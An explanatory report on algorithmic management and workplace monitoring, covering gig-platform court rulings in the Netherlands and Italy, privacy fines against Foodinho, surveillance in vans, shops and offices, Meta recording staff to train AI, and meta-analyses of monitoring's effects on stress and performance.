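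A second reviewer may not help if both reviewers see only the same data. For example, a driver might take a route three kilometres longer than usual because the police have closed a road, and the software might flag the trip as possible fraud. Two employees looking at the same map and fraud score would both correctly conclude that the driver took a longer route, but neither would know about the closed road. One employee who asked the driver why, or checked the traffic reports, would review the trip better than ten who looked only at the map.

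Reviewers will also probably approve too many of the software's flags if they must justify every rejection but can approve with a click. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because the software may be accurate. An employer could test for it by mixing in old cases that it knows were false alarms and counting how many the reviewers reject.

The court ruled in two related cases on the same day. In one, six British drivers wanted Uber to give them access to their data. In the other, drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, asked about trip allocation, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. Across the cases, the court classed setting prices, assigning trips, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud as automated decisions, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Drivers therefore had a right to know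 the logic behind those decisions.

Uber had to tell drivers whose accounts it had closed which factors it had considered and how much weight each one had, according to ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. This is much more useful to drivers than being told only that the software had detected "fraud", because a driver who learns that the main factor was a detour on a particular evening can look for evidence that the road was closed. Eurofound notes that the court did not let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. In October 2023, Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to provide what the court had required.

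Drivers may not have a right to an explanation of every decision that involves software. According to Metikoš (2023), a legal commentary on the rulings, scholars disagree about whether the GDPR right also covers partly automated decisions or only solely automated ones. If it excludes partly automated decisions, a company that claims to have human reviewers can refuse to explain its software. Drivers would then struggle to get the information they need to show that the review was symbolic. The EU's Platform Work Directive partly closes this gap for platform workers.

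### Drivers in Texas and elsewhere

Court cases cover too few account closures to show how often software closes accounts wrongly. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) provides some evidence from a survey of 127 people in Texas who drove or delivered for platforms such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. The survey ran from December 2022 to March 2023. Forty respondents had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them. Most of the 40 said they had received no explanation or an inadequate one.

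Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. The result is worrying, but it comes from fewer than 20 people who were cleared. Even with a random sample of 40, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, and this sample wasn't random. Human Rights Watch recruited people with the help of Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, and through flyers, social media and word of mouth. Of the 1,028 people who opened the survey, 476 answered at least one question, and 127 responses remained after Human Rights Watch removed ineligible, suspicious and extreme ones. It acknowledges that the results do not represent all platform workers in Texas.

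Median pay in the survey was $5.12 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Human Rights Watch calculated this figure by subtracting expenses such as fuel and repairs, as well as the value of benefits that an employer would normally provide, to allow a fairer comparison with employees. The figure therefore depends on the organisation's assumptions and on drivers' self-reported earnings. The platforms could provide better data, but none gave Human Rights Watch the pay figures it requested. Lyft replied that app-based work lets people fit their jobs around other commitments.

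In May 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* added interviews with dozens of platform workers in about a dozen countries, including Kenya, India, Lebanon and several Gulf states. Unions and other workers' groups helped find many of the workers, so the interviews show what can happen rather than how common it is. Susan, a driver in Nairobi, said that refusing trips lowered her rating, so she accepted some that felt unsafe. She had been suspended several times and said the suspensions grew from 24 hours to three days and then longer.

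Arjun, a delivery worker in Edinburgh, said that if he turned down an order for £3, the rider next to him might be offered £3.50 or £4 for it. Human Rights Watch connects this with Dubal's argument, but Arjun's account doesn't show that riders have personal rates. A platform might raise the pay for any order that nobody has accepted, in which case Arjun might have received the higher offer if the other rider had refused first.

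In Lebanon, drivers told Human Rights Watch that Uber still takes a fixed 25 percent of the fare. A fixed commission lets drivers check Uber's share, but they can still lose money on a trip. Dany, a 68-year-old driver, took a passenger from Beirut to Jounieh for about $9 and received $6.75. He found no passenger for the journey back, so he drove more than 40 kilometres in total and spent more on the trip than he earned.

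## Food delivery in Italy: rider rankings and the right to strike

Until November 2020, Deliveroo ranked its Italian delivery riders and let those with the best records choose their shifts first. Missing a booked shift for almost any reason, including a strike, could lower a rider's rank. A court in Bologna found this discriminatory. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), a law journal article, describes the ruling as probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination.

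### How riders got first choice of shifts

The judgment, Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), describes the ranking. Every Monday, riders could open a calendar in the app and book sessions for the following week. The best-ranked 15 percent got access at 11:00, the next 25 percent at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. Each group could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left.

Deliveroo ranked riders on two measures, reliability and participation, based on their last 14 days of work. Reliability depended on how often a rider missed a booked session. To count as present, a rider had to log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start. Participation depended on how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

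Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He said he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two, sometimes none, in the last. These figures reflect one rider's experience, but Deliveroo's own witness agreed that the first group had more choice. Riders could also log in without booking if a session still had room, though Prisco had never managed to do so.

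Suppose three riders have each booked 20 sessions and attended the first 19, and a rider needs a reliability of 97 percent to stay in the first group. All three miss the last session, on a Friday evening. Marco forgets, Anna is on strike, and Luca can't log in because the app has crashed. Deliveroo corrected riders' records only after a crash or an accident that kept a rider from working consecutive shifts.

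| Rider | Reason for absence | Reliability afterwards | Next booking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco | Forgot | 95% | 15:00 |
| Anna | On strike | 95% | 15:00 |
| Luca | App crashed | 100%, after correction | 11:00 |

The example is simplified because Deliveroo never disclosed how it calculated the scores. By Prisco's estimates, Anna could lose more than 20 hours of work the week after her evening on strike.

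Each group was a fixed share of all riders, so Anna's loss also depended on what her colleagues did. If every rider had missed one session to strike, their scores would have dropped together and their order would hardly have changed. The ranking penalised strikers most when few others joined, because they would have fallen behind everyone who worked, and this makes a strike hard to start.

### The Bologna ruling

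Three Bologna unions belonging to the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo's Italian company in December 2019. They could sue without naming a rider who had lost work, because Italian law lets representative organisations sue over collective discrimination when they cannot identify the individual victims. The judge, Chiara Zompì, did not have to decide whether riders were employees, because a 2019 law had extended protection against discrimination to self-employed riders. Italy's highest court had recently confirmed that this protection covers union activity.

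On 31 December 2020, the judge ruled that Deliveroo's booking system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The system was discriminatory because it treated riders who were absent for a trivial reason the same as those who were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child.

Deliveroo argued that riders could always stay off work without penalty, for instance by logging in and delivering nothing. But riders had to be in the delivery zone to log in, and the judge considered having to travel there incompatible with a strike. Riders could also cancel a session more than 24 hours ahead without harming their scores, but then Deliveroo could replace them and the strike would have no effect.

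The two sides disagreed about whether late cancellations harmed riders. Deliveroo said they did not, although it had warned riders on its website that cancelling late could lower their statistics. Its witness eventually conceded that late cancellations might reduce the participation score. Prisco said that they had helped to cut his reliability from 86 to 81 percent and moved him from the second group to the last.

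A company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo mainly argued that its riders were self-employed. It also said that the system benefited riders as a whole, because a cancelled session became available to someone else. The judge did not object to encouraging early cancellation, but held that riders must be able to justify an absence on legally protected grounds.

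Deliveroo had abolished priority booking on 2 November 2020, eleven months after the unions sued, and asked the judge to close the case. The judge refused, because the company still denied discrimination and the unions still wanted a ruling and damages. The judge ordered Deliveroo to publish the judgment on its website and in the platform's FAQ section, pay for an extract to be printed in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000 in damages plus their legal costs.

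A Deliveroo spokesperson dismissed the ruling as about a "historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used anywhere, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Sarzana, speaking for Deliveroo, also objected that the trial had not uncovered any actual case of discrimination, according to All Global News' *Italian court rules against discriminatory Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*. The judgment describes no particular rider who lost rank by striking. But the unions only had to present facts that made discrimination likely, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. The company could have used its own records to compare strikers' ranks before and after earlier strikes.

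### Penalising strikes without intending to

Strikers normally lose pay for the hours they do not work, but under Deliveroo's ranking they also risked losing future shifts. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that this made riders reluctant to strike. Her union was a party to the case, but the incentive she described follows directly from the booking rules. A scoring rule that discourages strikes weakens one of the main ways workers can contest their conditions, including the scoring rule itself.

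The unions claimed that Deliveroo had introduced priority booking when riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018. The timing is suspicious, but delivery companies also have an ordinary reason to discourage absences, since customers wait longer when riders do not turn up. The judge did not need to decide between these explanations, because under Italian law discrimination depends on a rule's effect, whatever the employer intended.

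The judge found that Deliveroo had knowingly chosen to ignore most reasons for absence. Its staff could correct a rider's record after an app crash or an accident, so they could have done the same after a strike. This undermines the defence that the software couldn't take reasons into account, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted to punish strikers.

Correcting individual strikers' records would create another problem, because they would have to tell the company they had taken part. Deliveroo could have avoided this by leaving strike hours out of every rider's statistics.

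Riders knew from Deliveroo's website about the two measures and the advantage of belonging to a priority group. But details important to the case, such as the company's procedure for correcting records, came out in its witness's testimony, and even the trial did not reveal the full formula. There was also confusion about which algorithm ranked riders. Wray, in *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm*, names "Frank", but Deliveroo had told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the ranking.

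Regulators can also examine such systems without waiting for a lawsuit. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, inspected Deliveroo's Italian offices in June 2019, six months before the unions sued. It also investigated Foodinho, which runs Glovo's delivery service in Italy.

### Foodinho's scores, tracking and blocked accounts

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021, in its first decision about riders. According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), it also ordered the company to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. GRC World Forums reports that riders whom the software excluded from work had no procedure to get human review or contest the decision. Foodinho also had to check the accuracy and relevance of its data, including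 maps, delivery times and customer feedback, because errors could lose riders work. It had 60 days to make most of the changes, but its parent company, GlovoApp23, had developed and owned the software, so Foodinho could not rewrite it alone.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. One of the problems was an "excellence" score that affected riders' working conditions. QuotidianoPiù (2024) says Foodinho calculated the score from four measures over 28 non-consecutive days and gave recent work more weight. If those were days on which the rider had worked, a bad evening would affect the score for nearly six weeks if the rider worked five days a week, and for 14 weeks if they worked only on Saturdays and Sundays. The effect would fade as newer work was added, but more slowly for occasional riders.

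The company also tracked riders' locations outside working hours, according to The Record's *DeliveryHero subsidiary fined $5.2 million for tracking drivers’ geolocation*. News Minimalist's *Italy fines Foodinho 5 million euros for breaching rider data privacy*, a summary of a Reuters report, adds that Foodinho shared location data with third parties without riders' consent. Location data from riders' free time could reveal who had attended a union meeting, though there is no sign that Foodinho used it this way. The summary says the investigation was prompted by a report that a rider's account had been deactivated after a fatal accident in 2022.

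The authority banned Foodinho from using biometric data, such as facial recognition data, to verify riders' identities, and gave it 30 days to delete the data. The ban protects riders' privacy but makes it harder to detect people who rent out their accounts. Foodinho also had to give riders a right to human intervention in automated decisions, more than three years after the authority first criticised the lack of one. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), Foodinho also had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings and comply with Italian employment law on remote monitoring.

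The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho did not contest the corrective measures and chose to pay a reduced fine. The company offered to help the authority create a data protection standard for the industry, but said the changes were technically complex and obtained another 90 days to make them.

### Judicial supervision in Milan

The Italian arms of both companies came under judicial supervision in 2026, Foodinho in February and Deliveroo in March, as part of criminal investigations into labour exploitation. Under this measure, a court appoints an administrator to work alongside a company's managers and help them end illegal practices. Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused Foodinho, which has about 40,000 riders in Italy, of taking advantage of workers in need. The accusations covered pay, contracts,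 safety and how the company used its algorithm to organise work.

Most of the argument since then has been about pay. Foodinho proposed raising its minimum payment per delivery from €2.50 to €3 and its hourly minimum from €10 to €14, and offered a new collective agreement. Prosecutors objected that Foodinho didn't count the time logged-in riders spent waiting between deliveries. They examined the earnings of about 26,000 riders in June 2026 and found that the company had recognised about 855,000 hours, or 71.4 percent of the total, which left roughly 13 unpaid hours per rider that month.

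If a rider is logged in for 100 hours and earns exactly the proposed minimum, Foodinho would pay for 71.4 hours at €14, or about €1,000. That is €10 for each hour logged in. A rider who is ready to accept any order has little control over how long the wait lasts, although a company could argue that some riders are logged in to a competitor's app at the same time or refuse orders while they wait.

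The prosecutors also calculated that more than half the riders fell short of the €14 minimum, with an average of €13.76. Glovo says practically all of them would reach it. Even if the prosecutors are right, the 24-cent gap matters much less than the unpaid hours.

Deliveroo reached an agreement with the prosecutors in August. Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026) reports that the company will raise its minimum pay from €10 to €14 per hour of "estimated active time", pay at least €3.77 per order and provide protective equipment. The payment for each delivery covers three minutes of waiting at the restaurant. Riders who wait longer will get extra pay, up to the average wait in their city. If that average is eight minutes, a rider who waits 13 will be paid for eight. Deliveroo hopes these changes will help end the supervision and the criminal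 investigation.

The company is also adding two bonuses to its existing ones, which include €600 for reaching 2,000 deliveries. The bonuses reward regular riders, as priority booking did. But a rider who strikes for an evening may reach the next bonus a little later, without losing the chance to book shifts.

Paolo Storari, the prosecutor in charge, also objected that Foodinho's use of an algorithm to calculate pay was "completely opaque" and impossible for riders to verify. A higher rate would not solve this problem. Riders paid €3 per delivery can check their pay by counting deliveries, but riders paid €14 an hour need to know how the software estimates their working time. Deliveroo's promise has the same problem because it also depends on an estimate of active time.

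The prosecutors also wanted Glovo to hire its riders as employees. On 21 September 2026 a Milan judge rejected the request and ruled that prosecutors should only ensure minimum pay, not decide what kind of contract riders have, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro*. The prosecutors appealed, as Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l’ordinanza del gip* (2026) reports. A Turin court had meanwhile ordered Glovo to pay for waiting time and reinstate a dismissed rider, according to QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* (2026).

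If the Milan judge's view prevails, the prosecutors will probably be unable to use the supervision to make Glovo explain its pay formula. Riders may have to rely on other laws to get that explanation, including the decree adopting the EU's Platform Work Directive, which took effect in Italy on 2 December 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026).

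## The spread of monitoring to vans, shops and offices

Warehouses, call centres and delivery apps are unusual workplaces because their software records almost every task anyway. Two large surveys, one of managers and one of workers, show how far similar methods have spread to other jobs.

### What managers and workers report

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the results in 2025. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 tools, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. About three quarters of American managers reported ten or more tools, while European firms most often had between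 three and five, according to another OECD summary.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on AIM-WORK, a European Commission survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. Interviewers called random mobile numbers between October 2024 and January 2025. Across the EU, 37 percent of workers said their employer digitally monitored their hours, and 36 percent said it tracked when they entered and left, for instance with a swipe card. Far fewer said it monitored them with cameras (14 percent) or monitored their internet use (14 percent), their calls or emails (12 percent), or their keystrokes, screens or documents (11 percent).

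Four countries took part in both surveys:

| Country | Managers whose firm has at least one of 15 tools | Workers whose hours are monitored | Workers whose calls or emails are monitored | Workers whose computer use is monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| Germany | 78% | 41% | 11% | 8% |
| Italy | 76% | 35% | 12% | 10% |
| Spain | 78% | 54% | 11% | 12% |

The managers' figures are higher mainly because they count firms, and a firm counts if it uses even one tool. If a building company with 100 employees has GPS trackers in its ten vans, its manager will report a tool, but only the ten drivers will report tracking. If every firm in a country were like this, the managers' figure would be 100 percent and the workers' figure 10 percent. The OECD also defined these tools very broadly, including software that collects data about workers without processing it, and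 acknowledges that this explains its high rates.

Workers can also report only the monitoring they know about. Roughly half of respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring practices, so the true figures could be higher, especially for hidden laptop software, which is much harder to notice than a swipe card.

For calls and emails, workers report more monitoring than firms do. Only 6 percent of European firms monitor conversations and communications, compared with 55 percent in the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. But 11 or 12 percent of workers in the same four European countries said their employer monitored their calls or emails. The OECD asked about the content or tone of communications, whereas some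 workers may have been thinking of software that only counts calls. Middle managers may also not know everything their IT department records.

American workers' reports are closer to those of American managers. In a survey of nearly 1,300 workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), more than two thirds reported automated monitoring and about a third reported automated management of their tasks or schedules. This fits the OECD's finding that American firms use many tools at once, which makes a worker more likely to encounter at least one.

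Recording working hours is the most common kind of monitoring and the least alarming, and the records can help workers claim unpaid overtime. Spain has required employers to keep them since 2019, which probably explains its high figure. The use of more intrusive methods varies greatly between countries. Half of Romanian workers reported camera monitoring, compared with 5 percent of German workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions could partly explain Germany's low levels of monitoring. They also estimate that about 2 percent of EU workers, or some four million people in a workforce of about 200 million, experience every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management that the survey identified.

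Researchers can use surveys to count monitoring tools more easily than to trace what employers do with the data. Function creep is easier to see in individual cases, where researchers can compare an employer's stated purpose for a tool with how the employer later used it, particularly to discipline workers.

### Cameras in delivery vans

About 8 percent of EU workers have their location tracked in a work vehicle, ranging from 3 percent in Greece to 24 percent in Czechia. AI cameras also record how people drive, and employers increasingly use them to monitor package and pizza delivery drivers, according to the Knowable Magazine article *Your boss is watching you* (WFTV, 2026).

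Amazon began putting such cameras in its American contractors' vans in 2021. They film both the road and the driver, and a vision model checks the footage for events such as a missed stop sign, too small a gap to the vehicle ahead, an unfastened seat belt or a driver looking down at a phone. Some events trigger a spoken warning in the van, and the system also sends clips to the employer.

The stated purpose was safety, and Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48 percent in a 2020 trial. Warning a distracted driver could plausibly prevent a crash, but the figure is the company's own and comes from a year when the pandemic had changed traffic. A better test would put cameras in a randomly chosen half of the vans and compare crashes per mile between the two groups.

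Drivers complained to journalists that the cameras also flagged innocent behaviour, such as glancing at a side mirror or being too close to a car that had just cut in. As with anger detection in call centres, false alerts can outnumber real ones. If 100 drivers each check their mirrors 300 times a day, and the cameras mistake one check in 1,000 for distraction, they will produce 30 false alerts a day. If those drivers are really distracted only 20 times a day, there will be more false alerts than real ones.

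According to drivers, alerts not only made the van beep but also lowered the weekly scores on which their bonuses depended, so a false alert could cost them money. Using the footage to find out who took a long lunch would be function creep, but using it to penalise dangerous driving isn't clearly so, since an employer can reasonably do that in the name of safety. The footage can also help drivers by proving that another car cut in, but only if they can see the clip and someone is willing to correct the score.

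### Patty, Burger King's headset assistant

Early in 2026, Burger King announced the rollout of Patty, an AI chatbot in employees' headsets. It tells staff when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to WFTV.

These two functions affect workers very differently. A message about the soda fountain helps the whole team and requires no information about any individual. Tracking polite words checks whether staff follow a rule, and the employer can use the results in at least three ways: to remind the cashier at once, to give a manager an average for the restaurant, or to keep a record of each person for appraisals. Only the last requires the software to identify the speaker.

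Fast-food workers already wore headsets to hear drive-through orders, and the headsets are now also used to check their manners. This is a form of function creep, even if nobody ever receives a warning because of Patty. Whether the checks lead to discipline depends on what restaurants store and who can see it. A simple safeguard would be to delete each cashier's results at the end of the shift and keep only the restaurant's total.

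Counting words is also a crude measure of courtesy. A cashier who patiently helps a confused customer but forgets to say "please" would score lower than one who merely recites both phrases. But such a rule is easy to understand and satisfy, unlike the empathy scores that some call centres use. It would probably also fall outside the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work.

### Keystrokes, screens and webcams

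Office software can log keystrokes and websites, take screenshots, read messages and photograph people through their webcams. Employers use it to protect data, check remote workers' hours and measure productivity. Security is the strongest of these reasons, since an employee with access to customer records can do great damage. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) defends monitoring that focuses on such risks, but also reviews cases in which productivity tracking and biometric tools went beyond their stated purposes or endangered privacy.

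Logs that help with security are much less useful for judging work. A burst of file downloads at midnight may well be worth investigating, but an hour without typing could mean that a lawyer was reading a contract. The Finance Sector Union told an Australian parliamentary committee that keystroke counts do not give "a complete story" about productivity, according to the committee's report, *Data, privacy and surveillance*.

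*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives an example of how missing context can affect an appraisal. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, treated patients with chronic conditions and often needed an interpreter. She said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then asked in performance evaluations why she took so long. The clinic may have collected appointment times for scheduling and later used them for evaluation, which would be function creep. If it had always meant to use them for evaluation, the problem would instead be that they measured her work badly.

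Function creep is also hard to identify when employers never disclose a purpose. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist monitoring, an operations manager at a construction company admitted tracking company vehicles by GPS without telling the employees who drove them. She thought knowing would make them more anxious. A manufacturing worker in the same study described software that turned the screen bright red after a ten-second break and showed everyone's productivity scores to their colleagues.

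People can also lose their jobs for objecting to monitoring, whatever it finds. In a New Jersey lawsuit described in Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her after she objected to software that photographed her about 160 times a day, or about once every three minutes of an eight-hour shift. She says her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. No court has established these claims. If they are true, the company punished her for refusing the monitoring, so a rule against using the photographs for discipline would not have protected her.

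*AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (Information Age, 2026) describes a report on workplace monitoring by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The report found that employers use tools ranging from keystroke tracking and AI-enabled webcams to fingerprint scans and wearable devices that measure brain activity, and that most workers do not know the full extent of the monitoring. One young worker had to stay on a Zoom call for her entire working day, and quit without another job lined up. The report relies partly on such accounts from unions, which illustrate the harms but do not show how common they are.

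The institute wants Australian law to require that monitoring be "fair and reasonable" and to let workers take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the country's workplace tribunal. The tribunal could then consider whether an all-day video call was necessary, even if the worker had agreed to it. This is an advantage over a rule that only requires notice, because a worker who needs the job has little choice but to accept the monitoring. But employers would not know exactly what they may do until the tribunal had decided some cases.

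### Data that leaves the workplace

Monitoring software can also send workers' data to companies that have no part in managing them. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) reports tests of nine monitoring programs by researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley. The programs included Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work, according to Northeastern University. The researchers signed up as an employer, created worker accounts, logged in as an employee and captured the data that the websites and apps sent out.

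All nine programs sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The researchers counted 121 instances, 76 of which involved managers' accounts, so the software also exposes the people who install it. The programs also sent information about online activity, such as the pages visited or the device used, to 145 outside domains. Only two of the nine vendors named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete. Three programs could collect a worker's location at any time, potentially even after a shift ended.

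The study counted 145 outside domains, although ABC News and the university's press release refer to "hundreds" of companies. Some companies own several domains, and Google controls at least two on the list. Some recipients provide ordinary services, such as Stripe, which processes payments, and Intercom, which provides customer support. The test shows what data left the programs but not what the recipients did with it. Still, an email address is enough for a data broker to link a person's job to an existing profile, and an employer that never intended this may not know it is possible.

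### Recording staff to train AI

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record their computer use to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The project, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots (The Next Web, *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*). Meta wanted real examples of people doing ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu, because its models were good at coding but still struggled with these actions.

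Employees could not opt out at first. Some feared that the software would capture passwords or immigration documents, and others feared that they were training their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The fear of being replaced had some basis. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, envisaged agents doing most of the work while staff instructed and checked them.

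More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the program. Meta first let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June it suspended the program after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has said participation would be optional if the program returned.

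Meta said it used the data for no other purpose, and there is no report that it used the recordings to discipline anyone. By that test, this was not function creep. But a company can't reliably keep such a promise without controlling who has access to the data, and for a time a manager could apparently have looked at what colleagues had typed. The protest may have worked partly because Meta's engineers are hard to replace and could find the leak themselves. Call-centre agents and delivery drivers rarely have those advantages.

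Using work records to train AI raises a further problem that limits on discipline do not address. The employer can delete a keystroke log after a month, but a model trained on it keeps what it learned and may go on doing the employee's task after they leave. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings before it suspended the program.

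## What experiments and surveys find about performance, stress and safety

Employers usually justify monitoring by saying that it makes people work better or more safely, while critics say it makes them anxious and resentful. Psychologists and economists have tested these claims since the 1980s. On average, they find no gain in performance and slightly more stress, but results differ widely between settings.

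### What the pooled studies find

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 63 studies of electronic monitoring in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They expressed the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | People studied | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
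|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Harmful behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

If 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored workers were ranked together by stress, a correlation of 0.11 would put about 555 of the monitored workers in the more stressed half, compared with 445 of the unmonitored. If they were ranked by performance instead, the correlation for performance would put 495 monitored and 505 unmonitored workers in the better half, which is practically no difference.

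Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects matter to someone monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people may get used to monitoring, and few studies last long enough to show whether they do.

The correlations also vary a lot around these averages. The researchers estimate that the true correlation with performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 between studies. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in six would have a correlation above 0.09, and about one in six would have one below −0.11. The correlation with stress varies even more, so monitoring would be associated with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

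A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues covers more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. It too found no correlation between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* (2026), and it found that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. König, who also worked on the first meta-analysis, reached largely the same conclusions in a wider review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024). The three publications draw on much of the same research, so they are less independent than they look.

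König suggests that the average effects may be small because monitoring has opposite effects that cancel out. An agent may try harder because her supervisor can see her figures, but also resent being watched. He also told Scientific American that workers may briefly improve and then return to their normal routines. Another possible reason is that people concentrate on whatever the system measures and neglect the rest. If that were the whole explanation, monitoring should increase the quantity of work and reduce its quality, but Siegel and colleagues found no effect on either.

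The studies leave it unclear whether monitoring causes stress. The correlation between the two was zero in laboratory studies, where researchers normally decide who is monitored. It was 0.16 in field studies, most of which only compared people who already worked with different amounts of monitoring. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies understate the effect because participants, such as students folding paper aeroplanes, do not risk losing a job. But field studies could also overstate it, because stressful jobs may attract more monitoring. The pooled correlation does not show which explanation is right.

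### Purpose, openness and intrusiveness

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the second meta-analysis, examined how the effects of monitoring depend on the way employers do it. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Openness means that workers know what the software collects and how the employer will use it. It seems to improve their satisfaction and sense of fairness without removing the stress.

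The effect of monitoring's purpose is harder to assess. Ravid and colleagues found no performance gain from monitoring that had no explicit purpose. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to determine whether monitoring causes less stress when it is used to develop workers' skills. The differences between the purposes they could compare were too small and uncertain to interpret.

Scientific American reports on a study of freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, in which top performers were allowed to turn off the monitoring software. Productivity fell by nearly 20 percent among those who were not told why, but did not fall among those who were told it was a reward for their impressive output. Both groups could turn the software off, so the explanation probably made the difference.

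FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises a study in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to respond to descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, people felt that the system invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being evaluated and accepted the system less. The participants were responding to imagined workplaces, and people may feel differently after a year in a real one.

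Two other features, targets and feedback, had large effects in the first meta-analysis, but the evidence is thin. Monitoring combined with performance targets had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.08 without targets, but the first figure comes from only two groups with 120 people in total. Monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, while monitoring without feedback had almost none. However, all the studies without feedback took place in laboratories and most of those with feedback took place in real workplaces, so the setting may explain more of the gap than the feedback does.

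### Theft in American restaurants

Some individual studies have found clear gains from monitoring. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that adopted a program called Restaurant Guard. Waiters can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale in the till, or by moving the item off the bill after the customer has paid. The program searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters involved. It flagged only cases too obvious for anyone to defend.

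The restaurants got the program at different times, depending mainly on where the vendor's installation team happened to be that week, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had just received it with others still waiting. This method, called a difference-in-differences design, subtracts the change in the waiting restaurants, which might come from the season or the economy, from the change in the restaurants with the program.

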